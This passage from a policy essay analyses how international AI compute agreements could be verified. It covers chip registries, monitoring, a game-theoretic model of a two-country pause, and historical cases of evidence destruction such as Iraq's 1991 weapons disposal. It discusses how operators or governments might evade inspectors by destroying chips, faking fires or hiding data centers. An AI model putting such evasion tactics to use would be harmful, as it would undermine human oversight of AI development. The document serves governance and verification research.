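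Interpol estimated that the *Thunder* had made $60 million from illegal fishing by 2013, according to Africa Defense Forum. Spain later fined the owner €8.2 million, or about $10 million (The Maritime Executive, *Owner of F/V Thunder Hit with Fine in Spain*, 2018). The fines totaled about $27 million, less than half of those earnings. Assuming the ship was worth $5 million, sinking it cost about 8 percent of its earnings. By comparison, the base-case operator gives up 40 percent of its gain when it destroys its chips.

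Drug smugglers have done the same with semi-submersibles, boats that travel with most of the hull under water. In 2007, the US Coast Guard approached one carrying nearly six tons of cocaine. According to Wilson, the four crew members opened valves to sink it, apparently aware that they could avoid prosecution if the evidence disappeared. Eleven bales stayed afloat. Wilson values them at more than $350 million, though that figure is more plausible for the whole cargo. A Coast Guard officer told DVIDS, a US military news service, that prosecutors had always needed at least a sample of the drugs, and that smugglers built these vessels to sink very quickly.

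Congress responded with the *Drug Trafficking Vessel Interdiction Act of 2008*. Anyone who knowingly operates or travels in a stateless submersible or semi-submersible on an international voyage, intending to evade detection, faces up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the vessel carried drugs, so sinking the cargo no longer prevents a conviction. A court may infer the intention from signs listed in another statute. The act also allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million and requires the US Sentencing Commission to take deliberate destruction of the vessel into account.

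Four men who pleaded guilty under the act were each sentenced to 108 months, then challenged its constitutionality in a federal appeal, for which Judge Martin wrote an opinion. The offense, titled *Operation of submersible vessel or semi-submersible vessel without nationality* in the US Code, still carried the same maximum sentence in December 2025.

A chip law could likewise punish operating a large cluster without off-chip records, or losing chips without a certificate, even if no one could prove a hidden run. The 2008 act is a useful model for defenses. Defendants can escape liability by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the vessel was registered, built to recognized standards, lawfully engaged in licensed work or using a working tracking system. Official registration papers, classification certificates and licenses are conclusive proof. The equivalent for a chip operator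 would be inspection reports and matched usage records.

The comparison has limits. Stateless semi-submersibles have few lawful uses, so Congress could ban them with little risk to innocent people, whereas most AI chips are used lawfully and some are lost by accident. The smugglers also sank their vessels in front of Coast Guard crews who could testify, but an operator can destroy its chips in private, so the verifier depends on the registry to learn that they are gone.

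The losses differ even more. The Coast Guard was about to seize the semi-submersible and its cargo, so the crew lost almost nothing by sinking them and stood to avoid years in prison. The *Thunder*'s crew also expected capture. An operator that destroys chips before anyone suspects it gives up $800 million of hardware it could have kept. A rule that confiscated the chips after a proven run would put the operator in a position more like the smugglers'. If the operator left the records in place, it would have a 95 percent chance of losing the chips anyway, which would make destroying them $760 million more attractive by comparison.

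## When the operator is a government

No regulator can fine a government that breaks an agreement on AI training, and the price of the chips hardly matters to it. But the reaction of other governments can deter it. In one illustrative model of a pause between two countries, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter one. With the same payoffs, a country that learns of a mass loss of chips should end the pause only if it is about 79 percent sure that the loss hides a violation.

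### Why charges on chips stop working

A government would break such an agreement mainly for a military, intelligence or economic lead over a rival. Suppose it valued the base-case run at $100 billion. If a missing-chip charge were the only deterrent, it would have to be about $3.1 million per chip, more than 100 times what the chip is worth. The $800 million of destroyed hardware would make little difference, since a hypothetical country that spends $300 billion a year on its armed forces would spend that much in a day.

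The charge would also be hard to collect from a government. An international body can't seize money from a national treasury, and a government that has decided to break the agreement is unlikely to pay voluntarily. Deposits held abroad would solve this problem, but few governments would tie up $100 billion to join an agreement.

Proof is also harder to get, because a government can control the staff, the data centers and the power records, and it decides whether inspectors may enter the country.

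That leaves the response of other states. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, and their proposed agreement would have members disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. A rival can also resume its own AI development, which takes away much of the advantage the violation was meant to bring.

### A model of a pause between two AI powers

Gan (2026) models this last response in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead. Each country can comply or advance in secret, and each pays for monitoring. If a country's monitoring detects the other's secret work early enough, it restarts its own program and the two race. If the discovery comes too late, the cheating country keeps its advantage.

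The payoffs are the same for both countries and have no natural unit.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the pause.

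Monitoring can change this if it works within the response window, the time a secret program needs to overtake the frozen leader. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other catches it and 3.2 if not, so it prefers to comply when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (chance of detection) + 3.2 × (1 − chance of detection).

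To remove a government's incentive to cheat, the chance of detection has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. With a 12-month window, that takes an average of 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. This low rate is enough because a successful breakout gains a country only 0.7 over complying, while getting caught reduces its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. But this level of monitoring gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, since 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed.

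Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to racing. Pausing instead of racing gains each country 1.5, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will therefore accept more than about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a secret advance only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries continue to install chips while their capabilities stay frozen. A secret program that starts later therefore catches up faster.

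| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once the payoff falls below 1.0, the countries would rather race. In the main example, cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. Gan compares the model with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China, which would last more than three times those 18.9 months.

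The date cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends in month 10.9. Verified safety research, matched by both sides, would extend cooperation to month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

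Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes the growth rate of compute and fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. In the model, being overtaken during the pause counts as a decisive loss, even though the leader in Gan's simulation still reaches the final capability milestone first.

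The threat to restart also has to be believable, as it is in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan's separate simulation of AI development gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Cooperation could be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The exact dates therefore mean little, but the finding that growing compute makes a pause more expensive to police each month is more reliable.

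### When missing chips justify a response

Gan assumes that every finding is true and does not consider missing chips. The application below uses the same payoffs but is not part of Gan's paper.

Suppose a country reports that a fire has destroyed 32,000 chips. Its rival can end the pause or keep waiting. Ending it leads to a race in either case, if an honest country would restart in reply, so it is worth 1.0. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the loss hides a secret advance and 2.5 if it was an accident. If π is the probability that it hides an advance, ending the pause is the better choice when

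1.0 ≥ 0.6π + 2.5(1 − π),

which means that π must be at least 1.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 79 percent.

The threshold is high because each country loses 1.5 from a false alarm, while the waiting country loses only 0.4 by ignoring a real advance. To justify a restart, cover-ups would have to be almost four times as common as accidents among chip losses of this size. In the earlier example of operators that lost a third of their chips, the 91 percent chance of a cover-up would justify a restart, but the 50 percent chance would not.

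When an agreement works, cheating is rare, so most large chip losses are accidents and a restart is hard to justify. A government thinking of cheating knows this. A 32 percent chance of a restart would deter it, but its rival has no reason to restart until it is 79 percent sure that the government cheated.

Milder responses would help. Suppose that stopping chip exports and demanding immediate inspections cost a tenth as much as a restart if the loss was innocent, and recovered half as much if it was not. Those steps would be worthwhile once the probability of a violation reached 43 percent. Governments could also agree in advance to take them after any loss without a certificate of supervised destruction, so that nobody had to prove a violation first.

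But investigating takes time. Gan finds that the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Time spent investigating whether a fire was real has the same effect if the secret program keeps running.

False alarms also make an agreement less attractive to join. If both countries expect a 10 percent chance that an accident will end the pause, the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the last supportable date moves to about month 16. Accidents do not improve deterrence, because an honest country is as likely to have one as a cheating country.

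How many missing chips are suspicious depends on how many chips the country has. If a country had a million registered chips, 5 percent failed each year, and 2 percent of the failed chips couldn't be traced, about 250 chips would go missing every 90 days. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 130 missing chips are enough to presume a violation, so an honest country with this many chips would exceed the threshold every quarter. It would have to track its broken chips better, or the threshold would have to allow for ordinary losses.

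A government's missing chips may also still be working. If inspectors came every 90 days, a year-long secret program that destroyed its chips before each visit would lose four batches of 32,000, worth $3.2 billion. Falsely reporting one fire and moving the chips to a hidden site would be cheaper and raise only one alarm. That alarm would at least come near the start of the program, when the rival still had most of its time to respond. If the government instead completed a single run and then really destroyed the chips, the model would already exist when the alarm came.

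In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) anticipates that governments might falsely report melting their chips. Baker suggests having inspectors present at the disposal, or requiring owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage would also keep the usage records available.

### Iraq's unsupervised destruction of weapons

Iraq destroyed banned weapons without inspectors present in 1991 and spent more than a decade unable to prove it. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision, according to the *Chronology of Main Events* by UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of the inspections. Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and secretly kept another 85. In March 1992 it admitted keeping weapons but said it had destroyed them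 the previous summer.

The inspectors' accounting, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), shows how much of this they could confirm.

| What Iraq said it had destroyed | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 85 imported missiles | Engine remnants from 83 |
| 7 missiles built in Iraq | No remnants |
| 210 missile warheads | No remnants of about 50 |
| More than 1,000 R-400 aerial bombs | About 500 too badly destroyed to account for |
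| More than 500 tonnes of missile propellant | No inventory or other documents to support the claim |

Iraq claimed to have kept no records of the destruction, explaining in a November 1997 letter to the Security Council that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody." But according to the United Nations report, Iraq had given inspectors an inventory of the destroyed missiles in late 1995, and UNSCOM believed that it still held other relevant documents. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) reproduces an UNSCOM briefing that quotes the letter and describes how inspectors checked Iraq's account against aerial photographs. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 special warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991, but photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction there. Iraq had also moved pieces of destroyed weapons and planted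 some at the sites, although other parts of its account turned out to be true.

UNSCOM concluded that it could not certify the destruction. In August 1998, Iraq demanded that the commission either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. The commission refused because the Security Council had required Iraq to make a full disclosure, and Iraq controlled access to the most important information.

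Meanwhile, economic sanctions continued. The Security Council had said in 1991 that they would stay until Iraq met all its weapons obligations, according to the Arms Control Association. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) describes how the United States and Britain attacked Iraq with missiles for four days in December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and how Iraq refused to let the inspectors back in.

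UNMOVIC (2005), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, wrote that the secret destruction had prolonged verification and removed physical evidence. Uncertainty about the nerve agent VX was still an issue in 2002. UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March 2003, ran to 173 pages. A US-led coalition invaded Iraq two weeks later, and its search teams found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

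Iraq violated the Security Council's resolution by destroying weapons in secret, and it denied having a biological weapons program until 1995. But it got little credit for the weapons it had destroyed, because the best evidence of their destruction was gone. A government that scrapped old AI chips without supervision could end up in the same position even if it had never hidden a training run. The rule in Scher and colleagues' Article V against destroying chips without oversight would therefore protect honest governments too.

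Even a nearly complete accounting can leave serious doubt. The inspectors failed to find remnants of two of the 85 imported missiles. The same share of 32,000 chips is about 750, which could perform 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at peak speed, almost six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that many lessons from Iraq may not apply elsewhere, because inspectors there had a postwar mandate and could go anywhere at any time. Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably have less access, which would make unsupervised destruction even harder to confirm.

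### Whether governments could enforce an agreement

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside these facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* also predicts that this would work for chips inspectors know about. If all other checks fail, the operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Faking a fire would also be hard in a building full of cameras and inspectors.

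Baker finds support for this view in nuclear arms control, where the strongest monitoring systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans have had no known major failures. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, inspecting AI chips would be no harder than the problems governments have already managed. That preparation includes secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, which still need development.

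The main technical doubt is about chips that governments never declare. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden computing capacity would fail before the other parts of an agreement. Satellites can reliably find a data center with about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is large. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. But even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips are impossible to rule out if a government tries to hide them.

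The same paper estimates that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for. The base-case run would need only 3 percent of them. A government that controlled enough of these chips could train on them and leave every registered chip intact.

Early nuclear inspections had a similar weakness. Inspectors focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite their visits. Baker describes four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated undeclared nuclear sites. In three of them, it acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. An AI agreement would probably depend on such tips too, but agencies do not always share what they know.

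Governments may also be slow to act on what they find. The IAEA can demand a special inspection, but by custom it does so only when it has credible evidence of a violation. Destroying chips could make that standard impossible to meet, because it removes the evidence. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Baker argues that it probably discovered the violation before Russia gained a substantial strategic advantage. In Gan's main example, a country has at most 12 months before its rival overtakes it, so the nuclear record is less reassuring for AI than Baker suggests.

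The proposals are weakest when the operator is a government. *How to Catch a GPU* does not specify what should happen after a violation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Monitoring would make it hard to destroy chips in secret, but a government could still expel the inspectors and destroy the chips openly. Other governments would know at once, but they would have to decide within months, without proof of what the chips had been doing, whether to restart their own programs.
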